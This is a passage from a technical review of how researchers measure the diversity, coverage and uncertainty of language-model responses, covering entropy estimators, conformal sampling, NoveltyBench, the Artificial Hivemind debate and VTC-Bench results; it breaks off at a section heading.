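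McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the usual calculation underestimates semantic entropy, and adjusted it using an estimate of the total number of meanings. One established estimate divides the number of distinct meanings observed by 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings seen exactly once and n is the number of responses. This is undefined when every response has a different meaning, so they modified it. Their adjusted entropy was more accurate, and the estimated number of meanings also detected incorrect responses well.

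The Chao–Shen estimator corrects entropy directly. It multiplies each group's observed share by 1 − f₁/n to make room for unseen groups, and uses the adjusted share to calculate the group's contribution to the entropy. It then divides that contribution by the group's chance of appearing at least once, so that rare groups that appeared also represent similarly rare groups that did not. This method also fails when every response falls in a different group, because all the adjusted shares become zero.

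SENECA keeps this structure but replaces f₁/n with what McCabe and Huang call a self-consistent missing mass. Let sᵢ be the observed share of group i and v an estimate of the number of unseen groups. SENECA finds the value of m that satisfies

m = (1 − m) × Σ sᵢ(1 − (1 − m)sᵢ)ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the missing mass expected after n responses from a model in which each observed group's proportion is multiplied by 1 − m and v unseen groups share the remaining m equally. The solution is the value of m that equals this expected missing mass.

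The method assumes that responses are independent and that unseen groups are equally common. It also needs a reasonable value of v, which a small pool cannot determine. For the oil question, Chao1's estimate of 2.25 unseen kinds gives m = 0.16 and the assumed 21 gives m = 0.42, but the resulting entropies are almost the same, 1.79 and 1.77. Shrinking the shares lowers each group's chance of appearing, and dividing by that lower chance offsets the shrinkage. This helps explain why McCabe and Huang found that their main results did not depend much on how they estimated v.

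The same stability limits the correction. The plug-in entropy for the oil question is 1.41, and the true value under the assumed probabilities is 2.51. SENECA recovers only about a third of this shortfall. If the missing probability of 0.21 were spread over 21,000 answers instead of 21, the true entropy would rise by another 0.21 × ln 1,000 = 1.45, but the estimate would not change. Haegeman and colleagues found that entropy could be estimated reliably, but the estimated missing mass in their real samples was only 0.2% to 5.5%. With ten responses to an open-ended question, the missing mass can easily be 20% or more.

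McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions, drawing ten samples at a time. The distributions had 2 to 50 groups and ranged from perfectly even to very uneven. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in entropy with 20 to 50 groups, for the most even distributions and for the most uneven of three long-tailed families.

| Distribution | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Best of the seven other methods | SENECA |
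|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Very uneven | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

SENECA had the lowest error for all eight families of distribution when there were more groups than samples, though its lead was negligible for the very uneven family. With ten groups or fewer, its error was within 11% of the best method's. An error of about 0.5 is still large, because it means the effective number of groups is off by a factor of about 1.6. SENECA also did best overall on 58 collections of tropical insects, with samples of 10 to 50.

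McCabe and Huang then used the estimators to detect incorrect answers from five language models on six sets of questions. They measured how often a method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. SENECA and four older corrected estimators all did better than ordinary semantic entropy, but their overall scores were within 0.00055 of each other. A variant of SENECA that used the similarity of the responses to estimate the number of unseen groups came third overall. The best detector estimated the number of groups and did not calculate entropy.

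A more accurate entropy estimate therefore does little to improve detection, which only requires ranking questions correctly. A correction that raises all the scores without changing their order has no effect. The bias becomes a problem when an evaluator uses a fixed threshold. Plug-in entropy rises with the number of responses, so a threshold chosen with ten responses would be too low for a hundred.

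### Deciding when to stop sampling

An evaluator who can estimate the missing mass can also use it to decide how many responses each question needs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does this in conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one. If the model often fails to produce the correct answer in any of its responses, a set built only from those responses cannot meet a guarantee of 95%. The paper therefore adds a candidate, "everything else", which covers every answer not among the sampled responses. A set that includes this candidate is always correct but tells the user very little, so it should be used as seldom as possible.

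The method continues sampling while another response would substantially reduce the missing mass. On average, response t + 1 reduces it by Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ. Answers seen exactly twice provide an estimate of this sum, because their expected number in t responses is t(t − 1)/2 × Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². The estimated reduction is

reduction from one more response ≈ 2f₂ / t²

For the oil question, a sixteenth response would reduce the missing mass by about 4/225, or 0.018. The method stops sampling at a threshold that keeps the average number of responses within a chosen budget.

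A small reduction can mean that new answers have become unlikely, or that the model has so many rare answers that one more response makes almost no difference. For example, if all 15 responses were different, the estimated reduction would be zero and the estimated missing mass would be 1. Stopping is sensible in both cases, since the remaining budget does more good on other questions. The formula also gives zero after a single response, so a rule of stopping at the first small value would never draw a second response. The inequality in the printed algorithm is the reverse of the one in the paper's theorem, and anyone who implements the algorithm needs to resolve this.

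Each answer in the pool then gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The researchers score the correct answers to a separate group of questions with known answers, and choose a cutoff so that the required share of those scores are at or below it. For a new question, the set contains every candidate with a score at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.7, "everything else" is included only when the estimated missing mass is at least 0.3.

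The guarantee holds on average over questions rather than for each one, and it requires the new questions to be of the same kind as those used to choose the cutoff. A poor Good–Turing estimate makes the sets less useful, but they still include the correct answer at the guaranteed rate.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 250 or 300 prompts from each of three reasoning tasks. Their main experiments used average budgets of 7, 20 and 30 responses per question. They compared it with two earlier conformal methods, using the same average number of responses for each. The table shows how often each method had to include "everything else".

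| Task and required chance of including the correct answer | New method | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| School arithmetic, 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates, 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The two earlier methods were not designed to use "everything else", so the researchers had to add it, and part of the gap may come from that change. The results also varied between random splits of the questions. For dates, the new method's 25% had a margin of 8 points and Conformal Language Modeling's 32% had a margin of 11, so that difference is uncertain. The gains on the other two tasks are much larger.

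## How do evaluators decide that two responses differ?

Any count of different answers, or estimate of the answers not yet seen, depends on which responses are treated as the same. Zhang and colleagues print five names that GPT-4o suggested for a dappled-grey filly: Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Comparing the exact text gives four different names, and ignoring spaces and capitalization gives three. Someone who sees them all as variations on moonlight and mist might count only one.

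### Five ways to compare responses

Exact match counts two responses as the same only if their text, or the answer extracted from it, is identical. It suits numbers, names and multiple-choice letters, and it rarely merges different answers. But it separates every paraphrase, so almost all long responses count as different. (If a response is a program or a molecule, software can compare what it does instead of how it is written.)

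Overlap scores allow for small differences in wording. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) breaks each response into overlapping strings of four characters, then divides the number of strings two responses share by the number that appear in either. Ignoring capitalization, "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" share 4 of 11 strings, a score of 0.36. The method doesn't require a model of meaning, and it works in Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Because it measures only wording, two stories with the same plot can score low, and two similarly worded advertisements for different products can score high.

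The third method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator calculates the cosine similarity of two lists and counts the responses as the same if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on the embedding model. Davey and colleagues found that different people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 with one embedding model and 0.727 with another. A threshold of 0.7 would fall between these averages, although both were calculated from the same set of answers.

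Embedding similarity is also a weak guide to whether two responses share an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model group responses by main idea, then checked how well the cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings predicted whether they were in the same group. For a typical prompt, a pair with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

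The fourth method is to train a classifier, a model that learns from human examples to label a pair of responses as the same or different. The fifth is to ask a general language model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a classifier for solutions to mathematics problems, which was right on 89% of 200 test examples, and includes a prompt that asks a language model whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information.

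The choice of judging model can affect the results. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether pairs of programs do the same thing, then uses those decisions to predict which programs are correct. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a slightly weaker model from the same family changed the accuracy of the predictions by less than 0.01 in most cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini reduced accuracy more noticeably. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own, and that their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions.

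### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* uses a trained classifier to decide whether two responses differ. It has 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected the prompts likely to have several good answers, and its choices matched the researchers' labels on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked.

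The benchmark treats two responses as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot count as one response if they differ only in the characters' names.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of model responses by this rule. They used 1,000 pairs to train a version of DeBERTa, a small model that analyses text, and kept 100 to test it. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs. Three standard measures of text similarity, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, matched human judgement less well. An appendix gives the accuracy as 71%, but the accompanying F1 score of 0.811 (a combined measure of missed matches and false ones) is consistent with 79% accuracy, not 71%.

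The software sorts responses one at a time. It compares each response with one randomly chosen member of every existing group and puts it in the first group for which the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, the response starts a new group. The score distinct_k is the number of groups after k responses.

A high distinct_k can come from ten different but useless responses, so the benchmark also has a score called utility_k that takes quality into account. It assumes that a user reads responses in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, called patience. A response that repeats an earlier group is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality u, from 1 to 10. The score is

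utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × (uᵢ if response i is new, otherwise 0)

where i runs from 1 to k. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. They take the quality from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, and convert its output to the ten-point scale. With ten responses, the weights fall from 0.224 for the first response to 0.030 for the tenth and add up to 1, so ten different responses of quality 10 score 10. If only three responses of quality 8 are new, the score is 4.4 when they come first, second and third, and 2.6 when they come first, sixth and tenth.

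Distinct_k rises on average as responses are added, but utility_k falls because a larger set gives more of the total weight to later responses, which are more likely to be repeats. A model that always gives the same answer, with quality 8, has a utility of 8 with one response, 1.92 with eight and 1.79 with ten.

Scores computed with different numbers of responses (k) are therefore not comparable. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reuses both scores with k = 8 and attributes that value to the original paper, whose main results use k = 10.

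Those results come from 20 models released by early 2025. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten independent responses to each prompt at temperature 1.

| Model | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

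Llama 3.2 1B gave almost three times as many different responses as Llama 3.3 70B, yet its utility was slightly lower because so many of its responses were poor. Davey and colleagues observed a related problem in very small models, whose responses in languages other than English became incoherent. Incoherent responses have little in common, so they count as diverse.

Smaller models in a family generally had higher distinct counts, but Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.20, above the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models now have successors, which these figures don't cover.

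### Comparing eight people with ten responses

Eight of the *NoveltyBench* researchers also answered each of the 100 prompts they had written. Their distinct count is not directly comparable with those in the table, which averages over all 1,100 prompts and uses ten responses per prompt, giving more chances for responses to differ.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by drawing eight responses from each of three models, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, to the same 100 prompts. With independent sampling, all three models were less diverse than the people. When the researchers asked for a different answer each time and left the earlier answers in the conversation, the models were about as diverse as the people. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original increased diversity only slightly.

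The two groups are not fully comparable, even with equal numbers. The researchers point out that all eight people work or study at one institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. But the eight were writing answers for a test of diversity, which may have encouraged them to be unusual. The classifier's accuracy on human answers is also unknown, because it was trained on pairs of model responses and many of the human answers were only a word or two long.

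Eight people answering once are also different from one person answering eight times, because someone asked repeatedly for the best car would probably name the same one each time. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people, since most people hear from many others but consult the same model. That comparison suits the question of how AI affects the variety of ideas people encounter, but it does not show that a model is more repetitive than an individual.

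### How comparison errors grow with k

A response counts as new only if the evaluator judges it different from every existing group. If each comparison wrongly gives "same" with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent, a response that differs from all g existing groups is counted as new with probability 0.9ᵍ. That is 90% with one group, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

The effect is severe in large sets. Suppose that every response is truly different, so the correct count equals k.

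| Responses, all different | Expected number of groups found | Chance that the next response counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 48% |
| 50 | 18 | 16% |
| 100 | 23 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 1% |

The classifier was merging distinct answers, but an evaluator who saw these counts would conclude that the model was running out of new ones. This error lowers the count by less than a third of its true value at ten responses and by more than 95% at a thousand.

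Wrongly judging responses to be different inflates the number of groups. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, and each comparison wrongly labels two responses different with probability 0.2. Ten responses then produce 2.0 groups on average, and a hundred produce 3.4. The growth slows because each extra group gives the next response another chance to be matched.

The *NoveltyBench* classifier misjudged 21 of its 100 test pairs. If the mistakes were split evenly between the two types, it was wrong about roughly a fifth of the pairs that were the same and nearly a quarter of those that were different. At such rates, a model that always gives the same answer could score near 2 from ten responses. These calculations are rough because errors are probably not independent. A classifier that misjudges one pair of phrasings will tend to misjudge similar pairs.

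These errors do not accumulate with k in the pairwise score. Let D be the true chance that two responses differ, a the chance that a comparison wrongly gives "same" and b the chance that it wrongly gives "different". Then

measured share of pairs that differ = D × (1 − a) + (1 − D) × b

If D = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the measured share is 0.55 at any set size, as long as the evaluator compares pairs directly without first sorting the responses into groups. An evaluator who knows a and b can solve for D from the measured share.

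False groups often contain a single response, so they inflate the number of answers seen once. If that number doubles and the number of answers seen twice stays the same, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass doubles and the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen answers quadruples.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with DNA sequencing, where reading errors create false species that are typically seen only once (singletons). *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (Willis, 2016) simulated samples from a community of 5,000 species. With correct counts, Chao1's typical error was about 6 species. Doubling the number of singletons to mimic sequencing errors raised it to 264. Deleting 80% of the singletons to mimic overzealous cleaning raised it to 163.

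This was an easy case, because a sample would miss only about 33 of the 5,000 species. Doubling the singletons adds about 164 false species to the observed count and about 100 more to Chao1's estimate of unseen species. Willis also tested an estimator that ignores singletons and predicts their number from the more frequent species. Its error stayed near 83 in all three cases, much larger than Chao1's error with accurate data. Willis does not recommend this estimator for drawing conclusions, and considers it essentially impossible to estimate the number of species without a reliable singleton count.

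An evaluator can reduce random errors by comparing each new response with several members of a group and taking a majority vote. People can also check a sample of the final groups for wrong merges and splits. This check should use the same number of responses as the evaluation, since a classifier that works well enough with ten responses may fail with a hundred.

### Artificial Hivemind

Some evaluators report average similarity without first grouping the responses. For example, in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat and tested models on 100 of them. In the main results, 25 models each gave 50 responses per request, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs of responses. This average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

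Responses from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page. The researchers also plotted 1,250 responses to a request for a metaphor about time and described two clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. From these results, they concluded that language models have a "hivemind" that could make human thought more uniform over time.

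Raters disagreed about how open-ended the 100 requests were. At least two of three raters judged 89 of the requests open-ended, but in about 19% of the ratings, the rater thought the request had fewer than three reasonable answers. Average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers and 0.837 for the rest, so the models varied their responses only slightly more when the request allowed more variety.

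### Which baseline?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to different requests. But any sensible writer's responses to the same request would be more similar than that, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary.

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a more demanding baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They measured it on responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Clustering software grouped the responses to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sorted the responses to 15 prompts by idea. The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude's sorting.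 The clustering method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to form the groups and to compare them, but Claude used only the text.

Among pairs with different ideas, 32% exceeded the 0.8 threshold using clustering and 20% using the language model's labels. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs exceeded it in a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so the stricter baseline explains only part of the effect. If the baseline applies to those responses, at least 43% to 52% of the pairs must share an idea for 61% to exceed 0.8.

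The ratio may not be exact. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of response pairs, but their chart appears to count prompts by average similarity instead. The baseline also comes from model responses, so any style that models share would make different ideas look more alike than they would in human writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to another statistic that lacks a baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses, took the 50 most similar and counted the models that produced them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct, and about 22 if all 25 were interchangeable, since the 50 responses would then be a random sample. A count of 8 is closer to distinct models, but nobody has calculated the expected count for 25 truly diverse writers.

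### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

To test the description of two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 15 models. Claude Fable 5 labelled each response by what it compared time to, adding a label for each new comparison. A separate reader, also a language model, labelled 100 of the responses without seeing the first labels. The two agreed on the main comparison in all 100 when synonyms were treated as equal.

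| Comparison | Share of the 750 new responses | Share of the 2,150 original responses |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The second column shows the results of applying the same procedure to responses from the 43 models in the original study. The shares add up to more than 100% because a response can contain several comparisons. In both sets, one metaphor dominated and dozens of others each had a small share. The responses are therefore concentrated, as Jiang and colleagues reported, but weaving is not a second large group.

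Part of the tail comes from responses that contain more than one answer. Of the 750 new responses, 132 gave a list of metaphors, all from 5 of the 15 models. Among the 617 responses with a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number of metaphors falls from 6.2 to 1.9. Before comparing models, an evaluator has to decide whether a list counts as one answer or several, because a model that writes lists gives more distinct answers in the same number of responses.

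Average similarity cannot distinguish this pattern from a set in which every response is a mild rewording of the others, since both can average about 0.8. The number of clusters is not a reliable substitute, because it depends on the size of the set. One clustering method produced 42 clusters on the original 2,150 responses but 16 to 18 on samples of 750 from the same pool, although those samples also came from fewer models.

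Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 11 other topics, chosen in advance, including food, love and the internet. Responses from the same model were more alike for time than for any other topic. Their average similarity over all 12 topics was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found, so newer models had not become noticeably more varied by this measure.

Whether diversity has improved can also depend on the measure. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the number of directions in which the embeddings spread, but the effective number of ideas, as labelled by Claude Fable 5, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The new prompt may mostly have changed the wording of the responses rather than their ideas.

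The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The caption of the metaphor chart now describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot, and the paper now describes the comparison with other requests as only a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline". The earlier version concluded that the solution must come from training, while the current one calls training one part of a broader approach that includes changes to sampling.

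### Human answers to the same prompts

A high share of responses using one metaphor does not prove that models give less varied answers than people do. "Time is a river" is ancient, and people given the same request might also use it often. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues have human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers for a small sample of answers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them and left them out of the analysis.

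Davey and colleagues selected a different set of 390 prompts, in 13 languages, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts have at least three human answers. They drew 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and used the same embedding model as the two earlier studies.

| Pair of responses to the same prompt | Average similarity |
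|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between how alike different models' responses are and how alike different people's answers are. The models' responses were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which many of the models handle poorly. Each prompt had 50 responses per model and only about three human answers. Having so few human answers makes the human average noisier but does not bias it, because the score is an average over pairs.

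Two other embedding models and a four-character overlap score also showed, in all 13 languages, that responses from one model were more similar to each other than responses from different people. The overlap score was 0.275 for one model and 0.133 for different people. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every response to 500 characters barely changed the overlap gap. This correction is crude because it compares the openings of most model responses with human answers that are mostly complete.

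These results support the claim that models are more alike than people, but they do not measure how often people share an idea. Models may resemble each other partly because they use the same tone and layout, while the volunteers write in many styles. On Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts, model responses with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, higher than the 0.657 average between people here. The prompts differ, so this is only a hint that shared style explains part of the gap. Settling the question would take a large set of answers to the same prompts, known to be written by people and sorted by idea with the same procedure as the model responses.

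## How many of the valid answers does a set of k responses cover?

A distinct count includes wrong answers, so a model can raise it by making more varied mistakes. Answer coverage, the share of a prompt's valid answers that appear in the set, avoids this problem. If a prompt has V valid answers and the model gives answer i with probability qᵢ, then

expected answer coverage = (1/V) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ]

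Coverage rises with k, but even an ideal model needs far more responses than there are valid answers to cover nearly all of them. If the prompt asks for a US state and the model names all 50 equally often, 50 responses cover 64% of the states on average, because many states come up more than once. With 150 responses, average coverage is 95%.

### Complete, partial and open lists

The formula requires a list of the valid answers. *SimpleStrat*, a method for making a model's responses more varied, comes with CoverageQA, a test set of questions with several correct answers that an evaluator can list. The paper measures coverage on these questions and uses distances between embeddings when the valid answers can't be listed.

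A set of responses can cover every valid answer even when the model strongly prefers one. In the developers' opening example, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock in 99 of 100 responses. In another set of 100, which included some garbled text, it chose rock 88 times and paper once, and two responses were invalid, which leaves nine for scissors. That set covers all three valid answers, but three responses drawn from it would cover only 43% of them on average, compared with 70% if the three answers were equally likely.

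For many practical questions, the evaluator has only a reference list, such as the diagnoses that doctors considered for a particular patient. Coverage then measures how much of the list the responses include. A sensible diagnosis that the doctors left out doesn't count, so a low score may mean that the model missed valid answers or that the list did.

A request for a joke or a story has no list of valid answers, so the evaluator has no total to divide by. The evaluator can instead report the number of different valid answers in the set, or compare the set with the best possible set of the same size.

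### Diversity coverage

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* uses the comparison with the best possible set, which it calls diversity coverage:

diversity coverage = total quality of the different answers in the set / highest possible total for a set of that size

For open-ended prompts, the paper uses the quality scores and equivalence classifier from NoveltyBench. It adds up the quality of the different answers and divides by the highest possible total, which is 500 for 50 answers with a top quality of 10. Forty different answers of quality 3 score 120/500, or 24%, and 25 different answers of quality 6 score 30%. Unlike NoveltyBench's utility score, this score does not depend on the order of the answers.

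Whether coverage rises or falls with k depends on its denominator. When a prompt has a complete list of valid answers and that list is shorter than the set of responses, the denominator is the number of valid answers, and coverage rises with k. For an open-ended prompt, the denominator grows with every response, so coverage can fall. For example, a model with five equally likely answers, each of quality 10, has a diversity coverage of 67% with five responses and 10% with fifty. Diversity coverage is therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

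Eighteen open-weight models each generated 50 answers to each of NoveltyBench's 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A model counted as dominant on a prompt if it scored at least 5% higher than every other model. No model was dominant on 30% of the prompts, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of them.

| Choice of model for each prompt | Diversity coverage at 50 answers |
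|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% |
| Best model overall | 23.8% |
| Choice by a trained classifier | 26.3% |
| Best model for that prompt, with hindsight | 33.0% |

The 33.0% overstates what choosing models better could achieve. It is based on the highest of 18 noisy scores for each prompt, so part of the lead is luck, just as a judge's errors inflate max@k. The classifier is a fairer test because it chooses a model before seeing any answers. It gained 2.5 points over always using the best model.

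The best model overall, a version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, was also one of the smallest. On the test prompts, it gave about 43 different answers with an average quality of 2.9 out of 10, while a model chosen at random gave about 28 with an average quality of 3.6. A user who wants a few good suggestions might reasonably prefer the randomly chosen model.

### How VTC-Bench decides what counts

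Le Bronnec and Yokota measured coverage on VTC-Bench, a set of five practical tasks. They chose tasks where software can check whether a result is valid and whether it repeats an earlier one, so that scoring does not need a judging model.

| Task (number of prompts) | What one response contains | When two valid results count as the same | Score for the set | Main budget k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (164) | One molecule with requested properties | Same core of rings and links (scaffold) | Number of different scaffolds | 20 |
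| Software repair (230) | One patch for a security flaw | Same set of functions changed | Number of different sets | 10 |
| Bug finding (188) | Up to five test inputs for a programming problem | Same group of faulty programs exposed | Share of known groups exposed | 5 |
| Diagnosis (302) | Up to seven diagnoses for a published case | Same medical concept | Share of reference concepts named | 5 |
| Evidence search (739) | One to five passages for a complex question | Same part of the answer supported | Weighted share of parts supported | 10 |

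Molecule design and software repair have open-ended lists of valid answers. Every molecule prompt has at least 1,000 matching scaffolds in a database of about 250,000 known molecules, so 20 responses could cover at most 2% of them, and the number covered is more informative than the share. The other three tasks have reference lists. For bug finding, the researchers took incorrect programs submitted to programming contests and grouped those that failed the same tests. This gave 6,422 groups, with a median of 30 per problem.

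These rules fall between comparing exact text and judging whether two patches use the same strategy. Comparing exact text would count two patches as different even if only their formatting differed. Judging strategy would require a person or another model, and the results might not be repeatable.

To estimate coverage at budget k, Le Bronnec and Yokota multiply each useful result's term in the formula for the rarefied distinct count by a weight. The weight is 1 for each scaffold or patch type, and 1 divided by the length of the list for bug groups and diagnoses. For evidence search, the weights come from expert ratings of the importance of each part of the answer. Suppose a question has three parts with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and 16, 6 and 1 of 20 responses support them. The estimated coverage is 0.51 for one response and 0.91 for ten. Most of the shortfall at ten comes from the third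 part, because only one response supports it and a random ten of the 20 would include that response half the time.

They drew 50 responses to each molecule prompt and 20 for each of the other tasks. They tested four open-weight models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 24 configurations.

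### Choosing a configuration for coverage

The table shows the four tasks on which the leading configuration changed between one response and the main budget.

| Task | Best with one response | Best at the main budget | Their coverage at the main budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 1.0, reasoning | GLM-4.7, temperature 1.2, reasoning | 5.81 and 6.31 scaffolds |
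| Software repair | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, temperature 1.0, reasoning | GLM-4.7, temperature 1.2, no reasoning | 1.54 and 2.04 patch types |
| Diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, temperature 0.6, reasoning | Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 1.0, no reasoning | 33.6% and 35.8% |
| Evidence search | GLM-4.7, temperature 0.6, no reasoning | GLM-4.7, temperature 1.2, no reasoning | 77.7% and 80.7% |

Only bug finding kept the same leader. All four changes remained when the researchers resampled the prompts, which tests for data noise but not for prediction noise.

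In software repair, 59% of DeepSeek's patches and 49% of GLM's worked, so ten responses contained about 5.9 working patches from DeepSeek and 4.9 from GLM. But DeepSeek's working patches often changed the same functions. DeepSeek produced one new type of patch for about every 3.8 working patches, compared with one for every 2.4 from GLM.

Evaluators usually choose models by the average quality of single responses. To measure how much coverage is lost this way, Le Bronnec and Yokota took the five configurations with the highest average quality on each task and calculated how far their coverage fell short of the best configuration's. They did the same for surface variety, which counts exact differences, such as distinct molecules or distinct patch texts. For evidence search, they measured how much the wording varied between answers written from the selected passages. The last column below gives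 the average shortfall of all 24 configurations, calculated from their published scores, which is the expected shortfall when choosing a configuration at random.

| Task | Choosing by average quality | Choosing by surface variety | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | 7.1% | 7.1% | 31% |
| Software repair | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27% |
| Bug finding | 12.3% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 13.8% | 3.5% | 9% |
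| Evidence search | 2.2% | 16.2% | 10% |
| Average | 12.1% | 11.0% | 17% |

Choosing configurations by average quality or by surface variety beat random choice on average, but not reliably. Average quality did worse than chance on bug finding and diagnosis, and surface variety did worse than chance on evidence search. On software repair, both methods picked the same five configurations, all from DeepSeek. At temperature 1.2 without reasoning, DeepSeek produced more distinct working patches in ten responses than GLM did (5.2 versus 4.7), but its patches covered fewer types (1.6 versus 2.0).

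The results also depend on which answers count as the same. If every distinct molecule counts separately, Qwen3.6-27B leads molecule design at both one and 20 responses. If molecules are grouped by scaffold, or by a coarser rule that ignores the links between rings, GLM-4.7 leads at 20. The repair rule records where a patch changes the code but not how, so two quite different fixes to one function count as one. A user who cares about the method of repair might rank the models differently.

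### Why coverage can rise when quality falls

A higher temperature moves probability from common answers to rare ones and to mistakes. Suppose a model gives one valid answer 60% of the time and another 1% of the time, and a higher temperature changes these rates to 50% and 2%. Average quality falls from 61% to 52%.

| Budget k | Expected number of valid answers, lower temperature | Expected number of valid answers, higher temperature |
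|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

With ten responses, the common answer will almost certainly appear at either rate, so losing 10 points hardly affects coverage. The rare answer's chance of appearing nearly doubles, from 10% to 18%.

This is probably why raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of Le Bronnec and Yokota's 40 comparisons, though it usually lowered average quality. For example, Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning produced valid molecules 28.7% of the time at 0.6 and 25.4% at 1.2. At 1.2, a user who asked for 20 molecules would get an average of 5.1 valid ones instead of 5.7, but they would include 3.6 different scaffolds instead of 2.8.

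Both exceptions were small declines in molecule design. The researchers did not test temperatures above 1.2, where mistakes may eventually outweigh the gain in variety.

Written reasoning improved average quality in 44 of 60 comparisons but coverage in only 36. In 23 comparisons, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Reasoning consistently helped in molecule design. In software repair, it reduced GLM-4.7's coverage at every temperature but hardly changed the share of working patches.

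### Does asking for variety help?

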